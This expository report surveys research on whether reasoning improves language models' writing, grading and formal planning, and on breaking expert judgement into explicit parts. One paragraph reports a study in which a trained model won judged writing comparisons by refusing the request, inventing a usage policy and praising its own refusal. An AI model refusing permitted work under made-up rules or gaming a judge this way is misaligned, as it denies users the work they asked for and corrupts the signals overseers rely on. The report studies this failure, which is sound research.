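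Since the researchers chose tasks that were known to trip people up, the results do not give the average effect of reasoning on judgement. Broader tests have mixed results. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense puzzles, extended thinking helped when the model had to look past the literal meaning to someone's social intent. It hurt on some trick wordings and questions of everyday physics, because the model sometimes replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that longer deliberation was associated with more failures on questions about what other people believe or want. Limiting the length of the thinking improved the results, so the length itself probably caused some of the failures, though hard questions may also prompt more thinking.

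*MMR-Life* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,646 questions about sets of mostly real-life photographs. Longer thinking helped with analogies but not with inferring a general rule from examples, which the grammar task also requires.

Thinking can lower accuracy even on tasks that require no tacit knowledge. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested two recent open models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B, with thinking on and off, on tasks that involve the individual characters in a text, such as recognising palindromes. Given one worked example, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without thinking and 0.819 with it, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way. Checking a palindrome follows a simple, explicit procedure, so a fall in accuracy with thinking does not by itself show that a task depends on tacit knowledge.

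### Thinking mode and open-ended writing

Open-ended writing is closer to expert work because it has no complete procedure or answer key, though it is still fairly different from judging a research proposal. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without thinking on two writing benchmarks and two sets of maths problems.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-30B-A3B, without → with thinking | Qwen3-8B, without → with thinking |
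|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 78.2 → 79.1 | 71.2 → 71.8 |
| HelloBench (writing) | 79.8 → 80.4 | 71.9 → 72.2 |
| MATH500 | 88.2 → 97.5 | 86.8 → 96.4 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 24.6 → 73.9 | 20.9 → 67.3 |

The two scores in each row for Qwen3-30B-A3B come from separately trained versions of the model, which may differ in other ways besides thinking. Qwen3-8B shows the same pattern, and it is a single model that the researchers switched between modes by changing the system prompt.

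They then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify what the reasoning models did in their chains of thought. On maths problems, the models often checked answers and backtracked, which helped them reach correct answers. On writing tasks, they mostly set subgoals and seldom checked or backtracked. Checking and backtracking were the two habits that mattered most for learning in the Countdown experiments. To check a paragraph, a model needs a standard to compare it with. The traces alone cannot show whether the models lacked such a standard or had never learned to apply one.

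### Are the writing and maths scores comparable?

Maths scores give the share of answers that are right, while writing scores are grades from a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. A writing score of 80 out of 100 therefore does not mean that 80% was correct. *R2-Write* also reports each change as a percentage of the starting score, 1.2% for WritingBench and 200.4% for AIME, which exaggerates the contrast because the AIME score started so low.

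MATH500 makes a fairer comparison, since the 30B model scored 88.2 without thinking and had little room to improve. Thinking still added 9.3 of the 11.8 points available, or 79%. On WritingBench it added 0.9 of 21.8, or 4%. A score near 100 on WritingBench may be out of reach for any model, but the gain is still only 12% of the gap between the model's score without thinking and the 85.9 scored by GPT-5, the best model in *R2-Write*.

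Scores may also bunch together near the top, so that a real improvement barely shows. This could explain some of the result for the 30B model, but it is a poor explanation for the 8B one. Thinking did not improve the 8B model's score, even though there was plenty of room to improve. The model started at 71.2, and later training raised it to 83.8 on the same benchmark.

The judges may also miss whatever thinking improves. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested for this weakness with 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. It used automated screening to remove texts with serious grammatical or factual errors, and excluded pairs that differed greatly in length. Trained annotators scored the texts for creativity, style and emotional effect, and at least two of three had to agree on which was better. Fourteen language models, used as judges without special training, picked the same text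 53.9% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. If the judges behind a writing benchmark are this weak on style and feeling, a story could become more moving without its score changing. The small gains from thinking therefore show that it did little for the qualities model judges can detect, but not what human readers would have noticed.

### Does reasoning make a better judge?

Explicit reasoning has clearly helped in some cases with grading, which is itself a form of judgement. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, had three small Qwen3 models choose the better of two responses, showing every pair in both orders. On difficult chat comparisons, thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 60.1% to 78.8%. Giving it seven worked examples without thinking raised accuracy only to 69.4% and used far more computation than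 thinking did. Thinking also made the model less likely to change its verdict after someone padded the worse response.

Jayarao and colleagues say thinking helps most on the difficult chat comparisons, but in their figures the same model gained slightly more on the reasoning category, which consists of maths and code, rising from 77.1% to 96.1%. The smallest model stayed below 50% on the difficult chats even with thinking. On safety questions, a written list of criteria helped more than thinking did. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 95.3% with the list and 87.7% with thinking. That makes sense if judging safety is largely a matter of applying an existing written policy.

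In many of these comparisons, the worse response contains an error that a careful reader can find. When *Beyond Correctness* filtered out such errors, the advantage of reasoning disappeared. The correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy across its 14 judges was 0.08. OpenAI's o3 at high reasoning effort agreed with the annotators on 48.1% of the English pairs, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, a model without extended reasoning, agreed on 68.7%.

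*Beyond Correctness* nevertheless recommends reasoning, because a 7-billion-parameter reward model (a model trained to score responses) that reasons before its verdict reached 81.8% on the English pairs. Two other reward models in the same family reached only 56.8% and 62.5%. They also reason first, so the difference probably lies in what each model had learned. In *RMGAP* (2026), by contrast, a reward model that gives only a score was right on 67.7% of writing comparisons, while one that generates text before its verdict was right on 62.4%. The writing samples were long, and superficial differences in formatting and phrasing may have distracted the models that generate text.

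Step-by-step reasoning seems to help a judge find faults it could explain to someone else. It seems to help much less when both texts are sound and one is better written, unless the judge has already learned to tell the difference.

### How much of the deficit comes from training?

Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried to add the checking and backtracking missing from their writing traces. A writer model drafted a piece, and a judge model scored it against written criteria and explained its faults. The writer model then rephrased the feedback as if it were its own reflection, with phrases such as "Wait, I found that...", and revised the draft. The researchers kept only revisions that raised the score. They trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 of these examples, then applied reinforcement learning in which a judge rewarded both good answers and useful reflections. The model's WritingBench score rose from 71.8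 to 83.8, compared with 81.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.

Much of that rise did not depend on teaching the model to reflect and revise:

| Training given to Qwen3-8B | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 71.8 |
| Final answers from the revision examples, without the reasoning | 76.7 |
| Ordinary reasoning and answers copied from a larger model | 78.8 |
| The same, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning | 80.2 |
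| Revision examples with their reasoning | 80.7 |
| The same, followed by reinforcement learning that also rewards good reflections | 83.8 |

Copying a larger model and then applying ordinary reinforcement learning gave 8.4 of the 12 points, and the revision method added the other 3.6. The most direct evidence that the written reflections help is that training on the revision examples with their reasoning scored 4.0 points higher than training on their final answers alone. The untrained model gained only 0.6 points from switching thinking on. Part of the deficit in writing therefore comes from how models learn to think, not from writing itself. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) supports this. Models that had learned to reason only on checkable tasks did not transfer the skill well to everyday requests such as drafting emails and outlines, but long chains of thought did help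 with such requests after models were trained on them with a reward model.

These gains depend on the judges, and a model judge can give a high score to a response that doesn't do the task. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained another 8-billion-parameter model using scores from a judge that reasons. The trained model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, as graded by a different model. It won by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and adding an assessment that praised the refusal.

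The improvement in *R2-Write* is probably more genuine than that, because the trained model also did better at translation and research reports, and the researchers checked that their criteria agreed with human judgement. *R2-Write* classified 70% of the revisions that improved the model's WritingBench answers as making the text clearer, deeper, more complete or more coherent, 20% as correcting facts or logic, and the rest as meeting a requirement that the draft had missed.

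But the method needs a judge that can identify a fault and explain it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues designed it for problems such as repetition, mistaken citations and departures from the request, and they set aside aesthetic judgement, which they say has no objective right or wrong. Rubric rewards, which turn written criteria into a training signal, also depend on what someone can put into words. An experienced editor may know that a chapter is dull long before working out why, and a model trained in this way would get no feedback until someone found the reason.

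## How well do language models plan, and what does a checker add?

Planning puzzles are much easier to judge than writing. Their rules are complete, and a short program can check whether a plan works, so researchers can compare how well language models plan with a perfect checker, a flawed one and none.

### What is a formal planning problem?

A formal planning problem has a starting state, a set of possible actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the changes it makes. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one where the goal holds. Researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language.

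The most popular example is Blocksworld, in which a hand that can hold one block at a time rearranges blocks on a table. It has four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table, nothing is on X, the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table, the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y, nothing is on X, the hand is empty | The hand holds X, nothing is on Y |
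| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X, nothing is on Y | X is on Y, the hand is empty |

Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Six actions solve the problem: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. A planner might instead put A on B as soon as A is free. That achieves half the goal, but the planner must then take A off again before it can move B onto C. Every action in that attempt is legal, so checking the actions individually would not reveal the mistake.

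Checking a plan is simple. A program goes through the actions in order, confirms that each action's preconditions hold, applies its effects and checks whether the goal holds at the end. The standard program for this is VAL. Finding a plan can be much harder because the number of possible arrangements grows very quickly with the number of blocks. In Simon's terms, the problem has a definite test and a full representation of its states and moves, and the only difficulty is the amount of search.

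### The case that language models cannot plan

Early claims that language models could plan were based mostly on common-sense tasks, where a model might simply have retrieved a plan from its training text. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) is a benchmark designed to distinguish planning from retrieval, using the kinds of problems found in the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs.

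Language models planned poorly in early tests. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) report in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that on average only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. Models did much worse when the actions and objects had misleading names. Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems but none of the 600 disguised with such names. A classical planner, a program that searches systematically for a plan, does equally well on both because it uses only the problems' logical structure. Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were probably retrieving approximate plans.

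Written reasoning did not help much at the time. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 on very easy problems in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower. GPT-4 solved 3.8% of them unaided and 59.3% after seeing examples of exactly this kind with the reasoning written out. The examples used towers of two or three blocks, and accuracy fell drastically as the towers grew towards 20, which suggests that GPT-4 had not learned the general procedure of adding one block after another.

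Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, in which a language model generates a plan and outside checkers test it. If the plan fails, the model receives feedback, which may be a bare "try again" or a list of every error, and generates another. With VAL as the checker, success rose to 82% in Blocksworld within 15 rounds and to 70% in Logistics, a set of delivery problems, but reached only about 10% in disguised Blocksworld. The checker guarantees that no incorrect plan is accepted, but the method still fails if the model never generates a correct one.

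They also argued that models could not do the checking themselves. In one of their experiments, GPT-4 was no better at verifying solutions to a graph-colouring puzzle than at finding them, and letting it criticise its own answers lowered its score because it rejected correct ones. They discounted some contrary claims because those were based on what they call tacit knowledge tasks, such as essay writing. There is little possibility of a checker for such tasks, so it is hard to tell whether a model's criticism has improved anything.

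Their claim about self-checking was too strong even for models of that year. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro check its own plan action by action, testing the preconditions and working out the next state. If it found a fault, it tried again with the failed plan and the criticism in its prompt. Success on problems with three to five blocks rose from 49.8% to 89.3% with no outside checker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68% to 89.5%, though the smaller Gemma 2 did not improve in Blocksworld. The critique instructions included every action's preconditions and effects, which Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues found essential for consistent checking. The model was therefore checking its plan against a written standard, which essays do not come with.

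### How do newer models compare with classical planners?

The early results no longer hold for reasoning models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports results on 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. The new Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt at each problem and no tools, and VAL checked the result. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem. In the latest version of the paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro solves 245 problems and the strongest classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solves 234.

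| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches to children with allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (collecting samples on a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes that nobody can pull) | 22 | 15 | 14 |
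| Spanner (collecting tools and tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 |

When every name was replaced with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems. Older models had larger drops. GPT-5 fell from 205 solved problems to 152, DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, and GPT-4.1 from 20 to zero. GPT-3.5 had solved none even with the original names.

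Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the disguised domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) from their structure alone, so it may have drawn on similar problems in its training text. It never recognised the other four domains, yet it lost seven problems in total there, the same number as in the four it recognised. Recognition therefore cannot explain most of its success.

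The models do best where a plan repeats a few patterns of action, as in Childsnack and Spanner. In Blocksworld, Gemini often takes every tower apart and rebuilds from the table. This standard method avoids most of the search but can make plans longer than necessary. Classical planners typically solve a problem within seconds on one processor core, while the models need large clusters of specialised chips.

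Models can also sometimes find the shortest plan. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, asked Gemini 3 Pro to dig chosen blocks out of many towers and stack them. It produced some optimal plans with over 100 target blocks, whereas the classical planners, limited to 60 seconds, reached their limit at about 25. But the shortest plan in these problems follows a known recipe, which is to clear whatever covers each target and then stack the targets in order. When the researchers put two target blocks in each tower, which breaks the recipe, the model still solved about 58% of the problems but found the shortest plan in only 10%, down from 21%. The model seems very good at carrying out a known recipe over many steps and less good at finding the best plan when the recipe fails.

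Two tests from October 2026 report negative results that are compatible with this progress. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026), disguising the names cut Qwen 2.5-72B's success on 40 Blocksworld problems from 67.5% to 40%, but that model is much older and weaker than the ones above. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) finds little evidence that prompting strategies or agent software give a system planning competence, but Corrêa and colleagues attribute the rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mainly to training for reasoning.

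### How do errors add up over a long plan?

If a model gets each step right with probability p and any mistake ruins the plan, a plan of t steps succeeds with probability p^t. At 95% accuracy per step, a 20-step plan succeeds only 36% of the time. By the same formula, small gains in per-step accuracy allow much longer plans. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the longest plan with an even chance of success has about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

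With a perfect checker and three tries at each step, the model fails a step only when all three tries are wrong. This happens with probability 0.05³, or one in 8,000, so a twenty-step plan succeeds about 99.75% of the time.

A flawed checker lets some wrong steps through. Suppose it accepts every right step and a fraction f of wrong ones, and the model tries until something passes. The chance that the accepted step is right is

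p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

With p = 0.95 and f = 0.5, this is 0.95/0.975, or about 97.4%. Over 20 steps it gives 59%, even with unlimited retries.

| Accuracy per attempt | Checker | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 36% |
| 95% | Perfect, three tries per step | 99.75% |
| 95% | Passes half of the wrong steps, unlimited tries | 59% |
| 80% | None | 1.2% |
| 80% | Perfect, three tries per step | 85% |
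| 80% | Passes 80% of the wrong steps, unlimited tries | 2.6% |

If a checker never passes a wrong step, rejecting right ones only slows planning. Otherwise, rejecting right steps also lowers the highest accuracy the planner can reach, because a checker helps only to the extent that it passes right steps more often than wrong ones. If the checker in the third row also rejected half of the right steps, an accepted step would be right 95% of the time, the same as with no checker.

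The same limit appears with real checkers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, let models retry short programming problems until their code passed a standard set of tests, then ran a much larger set to find faults the first had missed. Programs that passed the first set were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some of these models, the errors were so frequent that unlimited retries could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. When the researchers penalized faulty programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation were free. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard ones, on which a false pass is more likely.

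Mathematics has a similar problem when an automatic check covers only the final answer. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the automatic score stayed above the score from manual checking however many solutions the model produced, and false passes were more common on harder problems. Using a single value of f therefore overstates the checker's reliability on the harder problems, where people most want its help.

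The calculations for 20 steps also assume that errors are independent and never corrected. But if the model always gets the same 5% of steps wrong, three tries are no better than one and success stays at 36%. One error may also lead to others. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total. Models without extended thinking were more likely to make mistakes when the record of their earlier answers contained planted errors, and larger models were no less prone to this. Earlier mistakes did not affect thinking models. When asked to carry out many steps in one go, GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432.

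Agents can do better than the pessimistic arithmetic suggests because they often notice and undo their mistakes. If an agent repairs four out of five errors before they do damage, its effective error rate drops from 5% to 1% per step, and it completes 20 steps successfully 82% of the time. But something has to reveal the error, and the agent must still be able to reverse it. An agent can't get a Sokoban box out of a corner, although it can easily move a misplaced block.

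How soon an error shows also matters. Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2026), in *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience*, used a language model to split planning tasks into subtasks on demand. The model occasionally proposed a split that was valid on its own but led to a dead end much later, such as putting A on B too early. The system could not tell which choice had caused the failure, so it backtracked one step at a time, querying the model again as it went. On medium and large problems in two of the four domains, it ran out of its 30 permitted queries.

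### A million steps without an error

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle is a severe test of accumulated error. A player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, reasoning models solved the puzzle reliably with up to five or six disks but failed with more.

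In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disk puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model without extended reasoning. Their system, MAKER, calls the model separately for each move. Each call receives the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but not the rest of the history, and returns the next move and the resulting position.

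For each move, MAKER collects answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The chance of a perfect run is the chance of getting one move right, raised to the power of the number of moves. Without voting, a model that gets one move in a thousand wrong has practically no chance of a perfect run. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and a lead of three, which Meyerson and colleagues used, raises it to about 99.9%. The lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need few extra votes per step.

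Voting fails if the model keeps making the same mistake, so MAKER also discards answers that are badly formatted or unusually long. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

MAKER had no outside checker, but it could use agreement among answers instead because of three features of the task. A short list describes the complete state of the puzzle, so a new call to the model needs nothing else. The strategy determines a single right move in each position, and Meyerson and colleagues wrote that strategy into the prompt. Any two answers are either identical or different, so a program can count votes without judging quality. The researchers also knew the right answer to every step, so they could measure the error rate on a sample before paying for the full run.

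Voting can reduce accuracy when models share a wrong opinion. If a model makes the right choice 40% of the time and the same wrong choice otherwise, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its accuracy to about 23%. Meyerson and colleagues say that MAKER tests how well models carry out a plan, and they leave "insights" about how to solve a problem to future work. In their preliminary experiments, models also chose how to split up the multiplication of large numbers, with promising results, but multiplication has a known procedure and an exact answer.

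### What formal planning supplies

In all these experiments, somebody had already written down what each action requires and what it changes. VAL can show only that a plan works according to that description. If the description omits something that matters, a plan can pass every check and still fail in practice.

Language models can fill some gaps in a formal description of a task. *EvoPlan* (2026) tested planners on 134 household tasks in a text simulation, including a condition where some goals used terms missing from the formal action model. In that condition, the classical planner Fast Downward solved all 59 tasks whose terms were in the action model. It solved none of the 75 that involved heating, cleaning or cooling something, because the action model had no terms for those results. A system built on the language model Qwen3-32B solved 98.5% of the tasks. Language models can also write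 the formal description. *PDDLCoder* (2026) does this from ordinary text and reports 89.6% success, compared with 74.5% when the language model plans directly with a chain of thought.

These systems supply knowledge that is common or already in the text. Many documents describe heating food, but no document in 1971 connected the length of a wire to the failure of a TEA laser. A formal plan based on the circuit diagram would have let the builder stand the capacitor on the bench, and VAL would have approved it. The builders discovered the problem only because the laser did not fire.

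A model judge is a poor substitute for such a test. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) lists as an open problem that model judges are brittle when there is no correct plan to compare with, even for everyday planning. A research plan is even harder to judge, because nobody can list in advance what each experiment will change.

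## Can expert judgement be broken into explicit pieces?

When nobody knows a procedure for a task, people can try to build one by splitting an expert's judgement into questions simple enough to answer separately. AI researchers have tried this since the 1960s, and psychologists have compared expert judgement with simple formulas for even longer.

### Expert systems and the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

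An expert system is a program that applies specialist knowledge, often written as if-then rules, to problems in one field. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) argued that such programs get their power mainly from the specialist's knowledge and only secondarily from their method of inference. But experts could not simply recite this knowledge, because an expert, as Feigenbaum put it, "knows more than he is aware of knowing."

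One of his group's programs, PUFF, diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. Engineers worked with a lung physiologist on 100 cases chosen to cover the range of diseases. They turned what they learned into rules, ran the program on further cases and went back to the physiologist when it misdiagnosed one. The gaps and contradictions this exposed sometimes surprised the physiologist. After less than 50 hours, they had 55 rules that no textbook recorded. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with expert diagnoses about 90–100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match the engineers required. The test measured agreement with experts, so it would not have revealed a mistake the experts shared.

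PUFF's task was easy in some respects, because its input was a short list of measurements and facts about the patient, and an expert could supply a diagnosis for every case. For other systems, extracting the rules was often the hardest part of development, a difficulty that became known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. The textbook chapter *Learning Linear Causal Models* adds that many tasks have no human expert to interview. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) described "unrealistic expectations" of the field and proposed guidelines for choosing suitable applications.

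Asking experts about specific cases can still draw out a good deal of tacit knowledge. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses who could tell that a newborn had a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular incidents and identified a range of signs, some new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which then became the basis for a training programme.

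### Factored cognition and iterated amplification

An expert system contains rules that someone extracted in advance. In factored cognition, a more general idea, workers split up each new question as it comes. The research organisation Ought, which tested the idea with human volunteers, described it in 2018 as dividing hard thinking into "small, mostly context-free pieces". For example, to work out how many cells a frog has, one worker might ask a second for the volume of the frog and a third for the volume of a cell. Those two answer without knowing why they were asked, and the first worker divides the frog's volume by the cell's.

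Iterated amplification would use this kind of teamwork to train AI:

1. Start with a model that imitates what a person can do in a short time, such as ten minutes.
2. Have many copies of the model work together on a harder question, each on a small part. This step is called amplification.
3. Train a new model to give the group's answers by itself. This is distillation.
4. Repeat with copies of the new model.

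The hope is that the system becomes much more capable than a person while people can still follow each small piece of its work. This requires that hard questions can be split into smaller ones. If they cannot, a group of copies of the system may do no better than one copy, and repeating the process gains little.

In an early test from 2018, reported in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans had 103 programmers work on 40 mathematical programming problems. Each player had ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone new to the problem. The players solved four of the problems. They spent 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem, while one of them working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. This comparison is only rough because the time was spread unevenly and the players had little practice.

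In the longest of the failed relays, a one-line bug survived to the last of 41 players, because ten minutes was too short to understand both the problem and the code. One participant sometimes opened a ten-page document and spent the whole turn reading it. This player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. MAKER's million-step solution to the Towers of Hanoi was also a relay, but each new worker needed to know only the position of the disks, whereas a half-finished program has no such short description.

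Ought then tried splitting up the evaluation of answers, partly because checking is often easier than answering. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes experiments in which a judge had to decide what a critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest and the other tried to mislead the judge, though neither could invent quotations. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each went to another judge, who chose between the experts' answers in the same way. One question led to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and still had no answer after two months. Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

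In a simpler later experiment, Ought (2020) had experts break the arguments for claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews into subclaims and quotations. Separate judges rated each step without seeing the other steps, and a claim passed only if every step did. With the best settings, accuracy on 49 claims was 55% when judges saw only the claim, 65% when they also saw quotations and 69% when the argument had subclaims. But Ought chose these settings after seeing the results, and other settings gave accuracies as low as 55% even with subclaims. The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps.

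Some errors arose because the meaning was spread across a whole review. One critic called a group of activists "rich kids" and "brats", and judges who saw those quotations accepted the false claim that the activists were high-school students. Remarks elsewhere in the review showed that they were immature adults, but no short quotation made this clear. Another review had a favourable paragraph in which no single sentence conveyed much about the film's quality.

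Ought ended these experiments at the end of 2019 and moved on to Elicit, a tool for forecasters. A related approach, showing readers arguments for two competing answers, also had disappointing results. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added counter-arguments, but readers with limited access to the text still did no better than without the arguments.

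These failures fit a general objection to factored cognition, that some understanding forms only in one mind over time. A researcher who has worked on a problem for months may notice that two odd results have the same cause. If each result goes to a different worker, nobody has a reason to ask whether they are related. Someone must already understand a problem fairly well to know how to divide it.

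The experiments do not establish this objection. They were small, and Ought expected larger trees of questions and better strategies to help. People also split their own work across time, and the relay participant compared the game to returning to a project after a break and relying on notes. Current language models can read a whole film review at once, so they don't need such small pieces for a task like Ought's. The objection is stronger when the relevant experience is too large to hand over, or when nobody has written it down.

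### Where simple formulas beat experts

The best evidence that expert judgement can be broken into explicit pieces comes from psychology. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas forecast outcomes such as academic success and violence. Kahneman and Klein recount that the formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information available to the professionals. In 2000, a review of 136 studies found that formulas did better in 63 and professionals in eight, with no difference in the other 65.

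The formulas can be very crude. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared several ways of predicting an outcome from a set of cues, such as test scores. A linear formula puts the cues on a common scale, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcome, where 1 is perfect.

| Outcome | Human judges | Formula imitating each judge | Equal weights | Weights fitted to past outcomes |
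|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' first-year grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of graduate students by their teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 | Not given |

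Only the first and fourth rows involve professional judges, and the fourth row's 0.19, for the admissions committee, is based on only 23 students. Still, a formula that imitates a judge predicts better than the judge because it applies the judge's usual policy consistently. But random weights with the right signs did about as well as the judges' own weights.

The exact weights matter little because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to agree. Suppose X and Y are uncorrelated cues, each with variance 1. The sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a covariance of 4 and a variance of 5 each, so their correlation is 4/5, or 0.8, even though each formula gives double weight to a different cue. Adding cues also cancels some of the noise in each. If M cues each have a correlation r with the outcome and an average correlation c with one another, their sum has a correlation with the outcome of

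M × r / √(M + M(M − 1) × c).

Three cues with r = 0.3 and c = 0.2 give 0.9/√4.2, or about 0.44, which is much better than any of them alone.

Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing and reading cues but bad at combining them. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings did not predict survival time, but a formula using the features the doctors had recorded did.

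The formula still relied on experts to know which features of a biopsy mattered and to recognise them under a microscope. The skill of recognising them may be largely tacit. Linear formulas also work best when a higher value of each cue points the same way whatever the other cues are. This condition often fails in research. For example, a surprising result makes a project more promising if the apparatus is sound, but may be a warning if it is unreliable.

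The studies also scored both people and formulas against outcomes such as grades and diagnoses. Dawes thought equal weights were still useful without a measurable outcome, for instance in choosing students for the quality of their careers 20 years later. That is a reasonable extrapolation, but nobody can check it when choosing the students. Rubric rewards similarly combine written criteria using weights.

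Splitting a judgement into parts can help even when there is no score to predict. In the 1970s Denver's police wanted a new bullet, and the two sides argued over particular bullets. Two researchers asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on those aims. Because the policymakers could not agree on how to weight the aims, the researchers weighted them equally. They found a bullet that was better than the existing one at stopping an attacker and less likely to cause serious injury, and the city adopted it. All but eight bullets were inferior overall to some other bullet, so the ratings eliminated many bad choices before anyone had to settle the weights.

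### When does intuition deserve trust?

Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuition, while Klein had studied its successes. The fire commanders Klein studied usually thought of only one plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw trouble. Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree, but they came to agree on when expert intuition develops. The environment must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have enough practice, with rapid and clear feedback, to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, also describe a consensus that expertise appears only under specifiable conditions.

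A fire commander's work meets these conditions fairly well, because burning buildings often give signs before they collapse. Long-range political forecasting does not, and experts have done no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century doctor had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid, and he checked by feeling their tongues. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

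A person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is sound. Experts may also be skilled at one part of their job and not another. Kahneman and Klein give the example of auditors, who may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly.

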